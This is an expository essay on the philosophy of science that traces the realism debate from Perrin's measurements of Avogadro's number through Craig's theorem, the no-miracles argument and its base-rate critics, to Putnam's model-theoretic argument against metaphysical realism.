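# Three kinds of scientific realism and the debate over whether theoretical entities exist

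## Theoretical entities and the dispute before 1975

Scientific realism is the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are at least approximately true and that the things they describe exist, including theoretical entities. A theoretical entity, or posit, is something that scientists introduce in a theory and that nobody can observe with the unaided senses, such as an electron, a gene or a magnetic field. Anti-realists usually agree that the theories work, but they doubt that this is reason enough to believe that theoretical entities exist.

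The disagreement is as old as modern science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that Cardinal Bellarmine was content to treat Copernicus's sun-centred system as a useful device for calculating what astronomers see, while Galileo held that the planets really do orbit the sun. Such disputes arise because the evidence is indirect. A physicist who claims that a gas consists of molecules has seen only thermometers, gauges and glassware, and some other hypothesis might fit the same readings.

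### Atoms, 1882 to 1910

For most of the nineteenth century atoms were in this position. John Dalton proposed them in about 1805 to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, and the kinetic theory later explained the behaviour of gases by treating a gas as a large number of colliding molecules. But in a lecture of 1882, which Today in Science History's *Ernst Mach Quotations* reproduces, the physicist Ernst Mach called molecules and atoms "economical tools" and warned other physicists against taking them for realities behind the phenomena. This followed from his view that scientific laws are efficient summaries of experience and do not reveal hidden essences, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach* calls the economy of thought. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald also rejected atoms, and wanted to build physics and chemistry on energy instead.

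Physics gave these doubts some support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could find a consistent model of the atom, because the light that gases emit seemed to require atoms that vibrate, while the heat that gases absorb seemed to require rigid ones. Thermodynamics explained many of the same facts without assuming anything about what matter is made of. The physicist Ernest Rutherford (1909), in *Address of the President of the Mathematical and Physical Section*, recalled that scientists had generally thought a decisive proof of atoms was impossible in the nature of things.

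What changed the situation was a number. Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, for instance in 32 grams of oxygen. If there are no molecules, N counts nothing. The French physicist Jean Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, set out to measure it with an emulsion of gamboge, a tree resin, in water. Under a microscope the tiny resin grains never stop jiggling. The botanist Robert Brown had described this motion in 1827, and by Perrin's time several physicists suspected that molecules of the liquid were knocking the grains about. If so, the grains should behave like enormous molecules, and should thin out with height as the air does above the ground. The kinetic theory gives the rate:

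ln(n₀/n) = N φ(Δ − δ)gh / RT

Here n₀ and n are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height h apart, φ is the volume of one grain, Δ and δ are the densities of resin and water, g is the acceleration of gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin could measure everything in the equation except N, so he could solve for it. In one of his experiments the concentration of grains halved every 0.038 millimetres. Rutherford noted that the concentration of air halves about every 6,000 metres. Perrin obtained a value of 7.05 × 10²³ for N.

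A second method used the same grains but different physics. Albert Einstein had derived that a grain's average squared displacement along any one direction in a time t should be RTt/(3πηaN), where η is the viscosity of the liquid and a is the radius of the grain. Perrin and his collaborators tracked individual grains and obtained 7.15 × 10²³ for N.

Radioactivity provided a way to estimate Avogadro's number without using a liquid. Rutherford had shown that the alpha particles radium emits are charged helium atoms, and he and Hans Geiger could count them one at a time by the jump each caused in an electrometer needle. One gram of radium, without its decay products, emits about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per second, and in a year these form about 39 cubic millimetres of helium. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so scaling the year's count up to that volume gives about 6.2 × 10²³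 atoms.

Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, the English translation of his popular book, collected thirteen such determinations. Nine of them show the spread:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Distribution of grains with height | 6.83 |
| Diffusion | 6.9 |
| Spectrum of a glowing black body | 6.4 |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity: charge of the alpha particles | 6.25 |
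| Radioactivity: helium produced | 6.4 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 7.1 |
| Radioactivity: energy radiated | 6.0 |

The agreement is good but not exact. All nine figures fall within about a fifth of the present value, 6.022, and the values Perrin trusted most, from his own emulsions, were too high. Some of the estimates he had offered in 1909 were weak. The brightness of the blue sky, for example, then narrowed N only to between 3 and 15.

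Still, the methods could easily have disagreed by factors of a thousand. Perrin stressed that the procedures were too different for one result to have influenced another, even unconsciously; another physicist had worked out a value from helium only after Perrin's results were in print. Perrin judged that the agreement gave the real existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. If molecules exist, the values agree because every method counts the same things. The obvious rival explanation is coincidence, which became less believable with each new method that agreed.

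Einstein's formula added a different kind of support, a novel prediction, which is a correct prediction of something a theory was not built to fit. Physicists had developed the kinetic theory to explain heat and gases, without using measurements of wandering resin grains, so its success with the grains was harder to attribute to adjustment after the fact.

In 1909 Wilhelm Ostwald, who had opposed atomism, wrote that even the most cautious scientist could now speak of "the experimental proof of the atomic nature of matter". He cited J. J. Thomson's isolation and counting of charged particles in gases and the agreement of Brownian motion with the kinetic theory, which he thought Perrin had established most conclusively. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein note that estimates of molecular size had often matched surprisingly well during the nineteenth century, while Ostwald remained an opponent.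 Thomson and Perrin provided more direct evidence, since Thomson had counted particles and Perrin had shown that a visible motion obeyed the predicted law.

Mach was still writing of "hypothetical-fictive physics" in 1910, and historians dispute whether he ever accepted atoms, according to the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. *Mach Revisited*, which defends him, argues that he objected less to physicists developing atomic theory than to their treating atoms as real. If that is right, a more accurate value of Avogadro's number would not have met his objection.

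### Existence, literal reading and belief

Ostwald and Mach could draw different conclusions from the same measurements because "Are atoms real?" contains three questions. One is whether there is a world, with or without atoms, that is the way it is regardless of what anyone perceives or thinks. Idealists answer no because they hold that things depend on minds, tables as much as atoms.

Another question is whether we should take the sentence "gases consist of molecules" literally, as a claim that is true or false because of what gases are made of, or as shorthand for what gauges and thermometers will show. Someone who takes it as shorthand can keep saying it without meaning anything Mach would have disputed.

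The remaining question is whether the evidence justifies believing what physicists claim. A person may accept that the world is independent of us and that physicists are making literal claims about it, but still think the evidence is too weak to believe those claims. Ostwald's 1909 announcement is probably best understood as a change of mind on this question, since it concerned what the experiments had shown.

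A realist in the usual sense answers yes to all three questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 72% favoured scientific realism and 15% favoured anti-realism. The survey question named only those two positions, so the 15% may include people who reject different realist claims.

Stating what the realist believes requires two more terms, reference and approximate truth. Reference is the relation between a term and the thing it stands for. "Galileo" refers to an Italian astronomer, while "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning wood, refers to nothing. A theory is approximately true if its errors are small compared with what it gets right, though philosophers have no agreed way of measuring this. Atoms show why both ideas matter. Perrin conceded at the end of his book that atoms were "no longer eternal indivisible entities", because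 radioactive ones break up. A realist will say that Dalton's word "atom" referred to the same things as Perrin's, and that Dalton was approximately right about them although he was wrong that they never divide. If realists did not allow for such errors, they would have to conclude, whenever a theory was corrected, that the things it described had never existed.

### Doing without the entities

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and that nobody need believe their claims about what cannot be observed. It is attractive because it keeps everything an engineer might want from atomic theory and drops the part that might turn out false. The philosopher Hilary Putnam opposed it from early in his career. Mueller and Fine (2005), in *Realism, Beyond Miracles*, reconstruct one of his arguments, about very general principles such as those of geometry. Scientists sometimes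 discover that such a principle is false. But a principle can turn out false only if people had held it to be true, and a mere tool for organising experience is neither true nor false. The argument describes well how scientists treat their theories, but an instrumentalist can accept this and reply that scientists would lose nothing by treating them otherwise.

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a more definite view in 1927, which philosophers call operationalism. He held that the meaning of a scientific term is the set of operations used to measure it. An operational definition of temperature describes a thermometer and how to use it, and mentions nothing unobservable. It follows that two different procedures define two different concepts. Bridgman accepted this consequence for length, which surveyors measure with light and carpenters with rulers. It is awkward for Perrin's table, because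 the nine rows would report nine different quantities, and it would be hard to explain why they are nearly equal.

The logical positivists, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, tried to do the same with formal logic. Rudolf Carnap divided the vocabulary of science into observational terms such as "blue" and theoretical terms such as "electron", and hoped to define every theoretical term using observational ones. This was difficult even for simple terms. If "soluble" is defined as "if it is put in water, it dissolves", then in elementary logic a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water counts as soluble, because the "if" part is false of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Carnap's less ambitious later view, in which a theoretical term gets its meaning from its logical connections to all the other terms in the theory, so that "electron"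 means roughly "whatever plays the electron role". This explains how people can understand the word, but it does not remove the word from physics.

Perhaps one could remove a theoretical term without defining it. Perrin had already seen how to do this for his own results. Thirteen equations give Avogadro's number, N, in terms of measurable quantities. Setting them equal to one another eliminates N and leaves twelve equations that refer only to perceptible things. A physicist who has measured the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron can use one of these to predict how fast small spheres will diffuse in water, without referring to molecules. Perrin found this remarkable, but he thought it would be a mistake to discard the molecular theory, because nobody would have found the twelve equations without it and it could still lead to new discoveries.

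In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that something like Perrin's elimination is always possible for theories stated in formal logic. If a mechanical procedure can check whether any given sentence is an axiom of the theory, and the theory's vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical terms, then there is a second theory that contains only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences as the original. The second theory's axioms can also be checked mechanically.

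Craig's proof starts with a machine that can generate the consequences of the original theory one after another. Removing every sentence that contains a theoretical term leaves the observational sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. These have the right content, but axioms must be checkable, and someone checking whether a particular sentence is on this list might wait forever for it to turn up. Craig therefore encoded each sentence's position in the sentence itself. S₁ stays as it is, S₂ becomes "S₂ and S₂", S₃ becomes "S₃ and S₃ and S₃", and so on. To check whether a candidate is an axiom, we count its repetitions, run the machine until it has produced that many observational sentences, and see whether the last one matches the repeated sentence. Repeating a sentence does not change what follows from it, so the new axioms have the same consequences as the old list.

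Carl Hempel explained why this looked threatening in his essay "The Theoretician's Dilemma" (1958). Theoretical terms seem dispensable whether or not they succeed in connecting some observations with others. If they succeed, a theory like Craig's can make the connections directly, and if they fail, nobody needs them. Hempel rejected the assumption that their only purpose is to let people deduce observations from other observations. Scientists also reason from evidence to conclusions that are only probable, and Craig's procedure does not preserve such reasoning.

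His example was white phosphorus, which he treated as a theoretical term for the sake of argument. Suppose the theory says only that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire in air above about 30°C. A chemist who finds a lump that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine concludes that it is probably white phosphorus, and so expects it to catch fire if warmed. But every statement in the theory begins "if something is white phosphorus", so no observational sentence linking the smell to the fire follows from them. Craig's replacement therefore contains only truths of logic and gives the chemist no basis for the prediction. An instrumentalist could add a separate generalisation that links the smell to the fire, but would then need some reason to expect it to hold.

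Putnam replied more bluntly in his 1965 paper "Craig's Theorem". He argued that scientists need terms such as "virus" and "elementary particle" because they want to talk about viruses and elementary particles and learn more about them. Predicting observations is only one of their aims. He also doubted that anyone could sort the vocabulary of science in the way the theorem requires. A separate practical objection is that Craig's procedure needs the original theory as its input, so the replacement cannot guide anyone who does not already have that theory.

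The exchange established that being able to remove a word from a theory is poor evidence that the word stands for nothing. It did not prove that viruses or electrons exist. Hempel showed that useful reasoning relies on theoretical terms, but a determined instrumentalist can use those terms without believing that they refer to anything. Putnam's reply will persuade only those who already think there are such entities to find out about.

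Putnam came to think that "realism" named several claims, and in 1982 he distinguished three. Materialist realism is the claim that all facts, including facts about meaning and reference, are physical or reduce to physical facts. Metaphysical realism is the claim that the world is a fixed set of mind-independent objects with one true and complete description, and that truth is correspondence to the world. Convergent realism is the claim that the terms of mature sciences typically refer, that the laws of those sciences are approximately true, and that terms keep their referents in later theories, as "atom" did from Dalton to Perrin.

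## The argument from the success of science, from 1975

The best-known argument for convergent realism starts from the success of science, which instrumentalists also accept. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, which predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. In 1975 Putnam wrote that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, or the miracle argument.

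Putnam (1976), in *What Is "Realism"?*, compared positivists with George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist. Berkeley denied that matter exists, and he needed God to explain why our beliefs about tables and chairs serve us so well. Positivists do not appeal to God, so they seem to have no explanation of why calculations about electrons or DNA correctly predict what people observe if there are no electrons and no DNA. If those things exist, the explanation is that the theories are partly true accounts of how they behave. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

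1. Mature sciences, such as physics, make many correct predictions and give people a great deal of control over nature.
2. If the theoretical terms of these sciences refer, and their theories are approximately true, this success is what we should expect.
3. If the terms do not refer, or the theories are far from true, the success is an enormous coincidence, and nobody has another explanation that is as good.
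4. We should accept the best explanation of a fact as probably true, provided that it is a good one.

The conclusion is that the terms of mature sciences typically refer and that their theories are approximately true. Much of the dispute has been about premise 3, which Bas van Fraassen challenged in 1980 by proposing that theories are successful because scientists discard the ones that fail.

Perrin used inference to the best explanation to explain why measurements of Avogadro's number agree, and Putnam used it to explain why theories like Perrin's succeed. Putnam recognised that this makes realism a very general empirical hypothesis about science. El-Mawas (2021), in *Varieties of Unconventional Scientific Realisms*, objects that such a hypothesis should be independently testable, and that it is unclear how to test this one. Physicists who doubted what Brownian motion showed about molecules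 could turn to evidence from radioactivity, but there is no obvious second experiment to test the claim that mature theories are approximately true.

### Old laws as limiting cases

One place to look for further evidence is the way scientists replace one theory with another. Putnam drew here on an unpublished essay by the philosopher Richard Boyd, who stated realism as two principles:

1. Terms in a mature science typically refer.
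2. The laws of a mature science's theories are typically approximately true.

Boyd argued that scientists work as they do because they believe these principles, and that their methods succeed because the principles are true.

Suppose a physicist wants to replace a theory T₁, which makes mostly correct predictions but some false ones. If she cares only about observations, the new theory T₂ has to keep T₁'s correct predictions and improve on the rest. Many theories might do that. But if she believes T₁'s laws are approximately true, she can ignore most of them and consider only theories according to which T₁'s laws are nearly right in the conditions where they worked. Physicists say such a theory contains T₁ as a limiting case.

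Momentum is a simple example. For Newton, a body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum mv. In special relativity its momentum is

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the two formulas differ by about 3.5 parts in ten trillion. The slower the body, the closer Einstein's formula comes to Newton's.

Putnam claimed that keeping the old laws and mechanisms is often the hardest way to build a theory that makes the right predictions. Scientists try it anyway, and he credited this strategy with discoveries such as that of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravitation and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The strategy does not always work so directly. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's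 orbit, but it does not exist. General relativity explained the irregularity by correcting Newton's law, though it still contains that law as a limiting case.

Boyd was explaining both why scientists look for limiting cases and why the search succeeds. Scientists' belief in the principles is enough to explain why they search, but his explanation of their success requires the principles to be true. An instrumentalist can reply that T₁'s equations gave correct predictions over a wide range, so any theory whose equations come close to them in that range will give those predictions too. Putnam answers that there are other ways to preserve the predictions, and that an instrumentalist has no reason to expect this one to do better. His answer is more persuasive when scientists preserve a claim about something unobservable, such as a mechanism, than when they preserve an equation between measurable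 quantities.

### How a term keeps its referent

Convergent realists also say that terms keep their referents when theories change. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had challenged this in 1962, using "mass" as one example. As El-Mawas explains it, Feyerabend held that the mass of a system does not depend on its motion in classical physics but depends on the chosen coordinate system in relativity, so the word expresses different concepts in the two theories. On Putnam's reading, Feyerabend treated the laws that experts accept about a thing as the definition of its name, so the name refers to nothing if nothing fits those laws exactly. On this view, Niels Bohr was not talking about electrons in his early theory, because nothing fits his description exactly, and later physicists did not improve on his account of them.

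Putnam and Saul Kripke replied that scientific terms are not shorthand for descriptions. On the causal account of reference, someone introduces a term by pointing to a sample or an effect and applying the term to whatever is of the same kind as the sample or causes the effect. Other people learn the term from the first users and intend to use it for the same thing. Their descriptions of that thing may change completely without breaking the causal chain back to the term's introduction.

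Putnam supported this with a thought experiment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets in 1740, before anyone knew that water is H₂O. On a planet called Twin Earth, the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. A person on Earth and his double on Twin Earth associate the same description with the word "water", but the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ. So what they have in mind cannot be all that determines what they refer to.

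Benjamin Franklin would have said that electricity behaves in some ways like a liquid, collects in clouds and flows to the ground as lightning. A teacher today talks about electrons and charges. On Putnam's account, both use "electricity" to refer to the same thing, because the teacher's use of the word descends from Franklin's.

El-Mawas doubts that the account extends easily to unobservable things. Nobody can hold up an electron and name it, so whoever introduces the term has to say something like "whatever causes this". That alone would let too many terms refer. Chemists introduced "phlogiston" to explain burning, and a reaction with oxygen does explain it. If "whatever causes this" were enough, "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen, or to the reaction, and chemists could hardly have been wrong that phlogiston exists. Whether a term refers must therefore also depend on how its users describe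 the thing, and it is difficult to say how wrong that description can be before the term no longer refers.

Putnam dealt with this through what he called the principle of benefit of the doubt. When people use a description to specify what a term refers to, and factual mistakes make the description fit nothing, we should assume that they would accept a reasonable correction. Nothing fits Bohr's early description of the electron exactly, since real electrons do not have a precise position and a precise momentum at once. But there are particles with the charge and mass he specified. A hydrogen atom has one of them, and their flow through a wire is an electric current. It would be perverse to deny that Bohr was referring to these particles. He kept using the word "electron" without explanation when he helped to develop quantum mechanics.

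Phlogiston does not get the same treatment, because nothing in modern chemistry plays roughly the role that chemists gave it. Any correction that made the word refer would make it a word for something else. Putnam treated the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, the same way as phlogiston. But he thought Dalton's "atom", Mendel's "gene" (Mendel's own word was "factor") and Newton's "gravitational field" all refer.

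These verdicts are plausible, but they rest on present theory. We say that Bohr referred to electrons because our own physics contains particles that resemble his. So continuity of reference cannot be independent evidence that our physics is right. Putnam also gave a weak reason for adopting the principle, namely that it blocks the inference that present terms fail to refer because past ones did. El-Mawas objects that this begs the question against anyone who finds that inference convincing. Bohr's own usage supports the principle better, since he corrected his description of electrons while taking himself to be discussing the same thing.

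### Defending an inference by using it

Premise 4 of the miracle argument is a rule of inference, and some anti-realists reject it. They doubt that explaining well makes a hypothesis likely to be true, particularly when the hypothesis concerns things nobody can observe. The philosopher Arthur Fine complained that realists were trying to persuade them with "the very type of argument whose cogency is the question under discussion".

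Stathis Psillos tried to answer this in 1999, as El-Mawas recounts, with a version of the miracle argument about scientific method. Scientists choose theories by inference to the best explanation, relying on background theories, and this method reliably produces theories that work. Psillos argued that the best explanation of this success is that the background theories are approximately true. If so, inference to the best explanation tends to lead scientists to the truth.

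Psillos admitted that his argument uses the rule it defends, but distinguished two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, as in "the Bible is true because the Bible says that it is true, and what it says is true". An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to reach a conclusion that supports that rule. Psillos held that only premise-circularity is vicious. A defence of deductive logic has to use deductive logic, and few people count this against deduction.

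However, rule-circularity is a very weak test, because even a terrible rule can pass it. Consider the rule "whatever has failed so far will succeed next time". This rule has failed so far, so by the rule itself, it will succeed next time.

John Worrall argued in 2011 that the distinction has no substance, because anyone can turn an argument of one kind into the other. The argument "electrons exist, therefore electrons exist" is premise-circular. We can remove its premise and adopt a rule that lets us infer "X, and electrons exist" from any statement X. Starting from "snow is white", we can then conclude that electrons exist without having assumed it as a premise. Psillos could object that nobody uses this rule, whereas scientists use inference to the best explanation all the time. But then the support comes from our existing confidence in that inference, and the circular argument adds little.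 Worrall concluded that realists can offer a determined sceptic only an intuition that striking success is no accident.

Many anti-realists are not sceptics of this kind. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who finds nibbled cheese and droppings in the kitchen, and hears scratching in the walls, reasonably concludes that there are mice. A person who reasons this way about both mice and molecules has already accepted premise 4, so the circularity is harmless. Magnus and Callender, borrowing Peter Lipton's phrase, call such arguments "sermons to the choir".

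Scholars disagree about Putnam's later view of the argument. Mueller and Fine write that he realised his defence neither supported realism nor excluded instrumentalism. According to El-Mawas, he continued to support scientific realism with the miracle argument throughout his career.

### How common are true theories?

In 2000 Colin Howson raised a different objection. Even if true theories nearly always succeed and false ones rarely do, it does not follow that a successful theory is probably true. That also depends on the base rate, the proportion of true theories among all the candidates.

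Magnus and Callender explain the point with a medical test. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive: the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy. A person who tests positive has only a 2% chance of having the disease, although many people, including physicians, guess about 95%. Neglecting the rarity of the disease is called the base-rate fallacy.

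Bayes' theorem gives the corresponding result for theories. Let T mean that a theory is true (or approximately true) and S that it is successful. Then

P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) / [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not-T) × P(not-T)]

If true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time, the probabilities are as follows.

| True theories among the candidates | Probability that a successful theory is true |
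|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 |

In every row, success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20, so it is equally strong evidence throughout. But a successful theory is more likely to be true than false only if more than one candidate in 21 is true. A realist who thinks that half of all candidates are true and an anti-realist who thinks that one in 1,000 is true can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else.

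Realists can improve their position by requiring more impressive success, such as novel predictions. Even if only one candidate theory in 100 were true, a theory that passed the stricter test would be true with probability 0.91, provided that true theories still always passed and only one false theory in 1,000 did. Magnus and Callender reply that the base rate still matters, and that realists face a dilemma. If realists can find out independently how many theories are true, they do not need the miracle argument. If they cannot, they have to assume that a fair number are true, which anti-realists deny.

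Several philosophers have tried to show that there is no fallacy. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. But theories become established partly because they are successful, so nearly all established theories will be successful, whether true or false, and success can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate and ignore it. Even if that is right, someone who does not know the base rate cannot tell whether the answer is 0.17 or 0.95.

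Henderson (2017) objects in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* that the calculation treats theories as if scientists picked them at random. Scientists choose carefully, and the high success rate of science might be evidence that they tend to choose true theories. Critics have answered that we cannot infer from this tendency how probable any particular theory was to begin with.

The most promising reply uses a field's record to estimate the base rate. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed it in 2018, and Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends it. They begin with all the theories that scientists in a field have tested and count how many succeeded. If k is the highest rate at which false theories succeed, then

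P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

The reasoning is that false theories can account for a success rate of at most k, so true theories must account for the rest. Suppose that 30 of the 100 theories tested in some field were successful, that true theories always succeed, and that false ones succeed 5% of the time. Then about 26 of the theories must be true, because 26 true theories and about 4 false ones make 30 successes. A successful theory in this field is therefore true with probability 0.88. If only one of the 100 theories were true, we would expect about six successes. At the same 5% rate, an overall success rate of about one in ten would be enough to make a successful theory more likely true than not.

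This answers Howson's charge that the conclusion does not follow, but it requires a count that may be impossible. Magnus and Callender had already argued that nobody can list, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists considered. Nyström replies that a rough range may be enough. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks a purely probabilistic version of the miracle argument is unlikely to succeed, and considers whether realists would do better to treat it as an inference to the best explanation, which would bring back the problem of circularity.

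Nyström discusses two further objections from Florian Boge. One is that success may not carry over from old theories to new ones. If a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well, that is little reason to trust a new forecaster merely because she also talks about the weather. Nyström answers that if we know nothing else about a new theory, the field's record is the best guide we have, and that anyone who thinks a particular theory is different should say why.

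Boge's other objection concerns theories that contradict one another. Suppose the 100 theories fall into ten equal groups and no theory in one group is compatible with any theory in another. Then at most ten are true. If 30 succeeded, at least 20 of the 90 or more false theories did, which is over 20%, not 5%. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but says it counts against the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, not against the method of estimating from the record. He is right about the logic, but realists need that assumption as much as they need the method, and only the history of science can show whether it is correct.

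### Arguing case by case

Magnus and Callender recommend replacing wholesale arguments, which are about mature science as a whole, with retail arguments about particular things. Perrin, for example, defended atoms with measurements, not by saying that most theories about atoms turn out to be true. Retail arguments can involve base rates too, but scientists can often find these out. Physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other processes would produce events that looked like it, and they could calculate this from theories they had tested separately.

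A strong enough retail argument can also overcome a low starting probability. Suppose someone gave molecules one chance in 1,000 of existing, and thought Perrin's methods had one chance in a million of agreeing so well if molecules did not exist. The agreement should then raise the probability that molecules exist to about 0.999. These figures are illustrative, but a reader of Perrin can argue about them by examining his methods, which is much easier than arguing about the proportion of true theories in science.

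Devitt (2020), in *An Ignored Argument for Scientific Realism*, also prefers to explain the phenomena that scientists observe rather than the success of their theories. He considers the miracle argument dubious, but thinks there is a good argument that realism best explains those phenomena. If molecules explain why resin grains jiggle, we already have a reason to believe in molecules, and the success of molecular theory does not obviously add another.

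The drawback of retail arguments is that they support a general conclusion only if the cases are representative, and anyone who claims they are is back to making a statistical argument about science. A critic might say that whatever made it reasonable to believe in atoms would justify belief wherever it was present. Magnus and Callender accept that such a criterion is possible, but they expect it to be too long and complicated to be very useful.

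### Does success support convergence?

The miracle argument, if it works, supports Boyd's two principles. El-Mawas points out that it does not support the further claim that later theories keep the referents of earlier ones. An approximately true theory would make good predictions today whatever earlier scientists had been talking about. If every past theory had been as mistaken as the theory of phlogiston and ours were the first to get things right, ours would be just as successful.

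The argument from limiting cases bears on convergence because it concerns pairs of theories, but it supports the survival of laws better than the survival of referents. Physicists can show mathematically that Newton's law of gravitation is a limiting case of general relativity, but this does not settle whether Newton's gravitational field and Einstein's curved spacetime are the same thing under two descriptions. Putnam thought they were, but he needed the principle of benefit of the doubt to reach that conclusion. He accepted that giving past scientists the benefit of the doubt would become unreasonable if later theories stopped preserving earlier ones as limiting cases.

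## Putnam's argument against metaphysical realism, 1976 to 2016

In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in December 1976, Putnam argued that metaphysical realists cannot explain which relation between words and objects is reference. Convergent realists also assume that there is one such relation when they claim that "electron" has kept its referent since Bohr's time. Putnam still held convergent realism, however, and the published address, *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977), treats realism as an empirical theory that explains why earlier theories are often limiting cases of later ones. Convergent and metaphysical realism are two of the three kinds he would distinguish in 1982. Sankey (2018), in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, quotes Putnam's 1981 statement of the three theses of metaphysical realism: there is a fixed totality of mind-independent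 objects, the world has exactly one true and complete description, and truth is correspondence.

Putnam thought the most important consequence of metaphysical realism was that truth does not depend on evidence. If a theory is true or false only because of how the objects are, it could pass every possible test and still be false. His example was a brain kept alive in a vat by a scientist, while a computer sends it all the signals an ordinary life would produce. The brain's best theory would fit its experience perfectly but be wrong about nearly everything. A metaphysical realist has to admit that we might be brains in vats, and Putnam tried to show that this idea makes no sense.

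### Could an ideal theory be false?

His argument uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies ways of interpreting sentences. An interpretation consists of a collection of objects and an assignment of words to them. Each name stands for one object, and each predicate applies to certain objects, or to certain pairs of objects if it is a predicate like "is heavier than". If every sentence of a theory is true under an interpretation, that interpretation is a model of the theory. The argument then goes as follows:

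1. Let T be a theory that is ideal by every standard we have. It is consistent, it predicts every observation correctly, and it is simple, elegant and plausible. We leave open only whether it is true.
2. Every consistent theory (in the kind of formal language Putnam has in mind) has a model. Putnam assumes that the world contains infinitely many things and that T agrees about this. Another theorem then guarantees that T has models of every infinite size, so we can choose a model M with exactly as many objects as the world.
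3. Pair each object in M with one thing in the world, leaving nothing over on either side.
4. Reinterpret T using this pairing. If a name stood for some object in M, it now stands for that object's partner in the world, and we treat the predicates in the same way.
5. The pairing keeps the whole pattern of M intact. Since every sentence of T was true in M, every sentence of T is now true of the world.

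A metaphysical realist will object that T's words do not mean this, because "cow" now applies to whatever was paired with certain objects in M, which might be numbers. Putnam asks what makes this interpretation wrong. Observation does not rule it out, because T contains "there is a cow in front of me now" only if everything seems exactly as if there were a cow, and the new interpretation makes the sentence true in just those cases. Simplicity and elegance do not rule it out either, because T has these qualities however we interpret it. If nothing else can rule the interpretation out, then T is true, and an ideal theory cannot be false.

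The mathematics matters less than it seems to. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that any consistent theory, ideal or not, is true under some interpretation if the world contains enough things. He also noted that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument in 1928. If the theory is ideal, the interpretation will also agree with what people observe. Lewis found the conclusion incredible, since it means that an ideal theory could be wrong only about how many things there are. He compared Putnam to someone who offers a proof that there are no people. We know that such a proof contains a mistake, and we can learn something by finding it.

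### Shifting three objects

Putnam also had a simpler argument, which starts with sentences that are already true and shows that their truth does not settle what their words refer to. Suppose the world contains only three objects, a, b and c, and that a language has the names "A", "B" and "C" for them. The predicate "F" applies only to a, and "R" applies only to the pair (a, b), in that order. Now replace a with b, b with c, and c with a, in the names and predicates alike:

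| Word | Original interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | a | b |
| "B" | b | c |
| "C" | c | a |
| "F" | a | b |
| "R" | (a, b) | (b, c) |

"A is F" was true because "A" stood for a and "F" applied to a. It is still true because "A" now stands for b and "F" now applies to b. "B is F" was false because "F" did not apply to b, and it is still false because "F" does not apply to c. "A bears R to B" was true because "R" applied to the pair (a, b), and it is still true because "R" now applies to the pair (b, c). "B bears R to A" is false under both interpretations.

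The language has twelve simple sentences like these, and all twelve keep their truth values, because a predicate now applies to an object exactly when it used to apply to the preceding object. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs too, since they depend only on the truth values of their parts. So do sentences with "something" and "everything", because the shift neither adds nor removes objects. If exactly one thing was F before, exactly one thing is F now.

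Three objects can stand in six different orders, so there are six interpretations that make the same sentences true. For the actual world the number is enormous. Even a list of every true English sentence would not determine whether "cat" refers to cats or to cherries (Putnam's example), because we could reinterpret the other words to match. Button (2013) stresses in *The Limits of Realism* that the argument is a reductio, meaning that Putnam thought this result was absurd and took it as a reason to reject the view that led to it.

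### "Just more theory"

The obvious reply is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam had defended a causal account of reference only a few years earlier. He now answered that the metaphysical realist has the same problem with the word "causes" as with the word "cat", and he later wrote that a causal theory of reference is just more theory.

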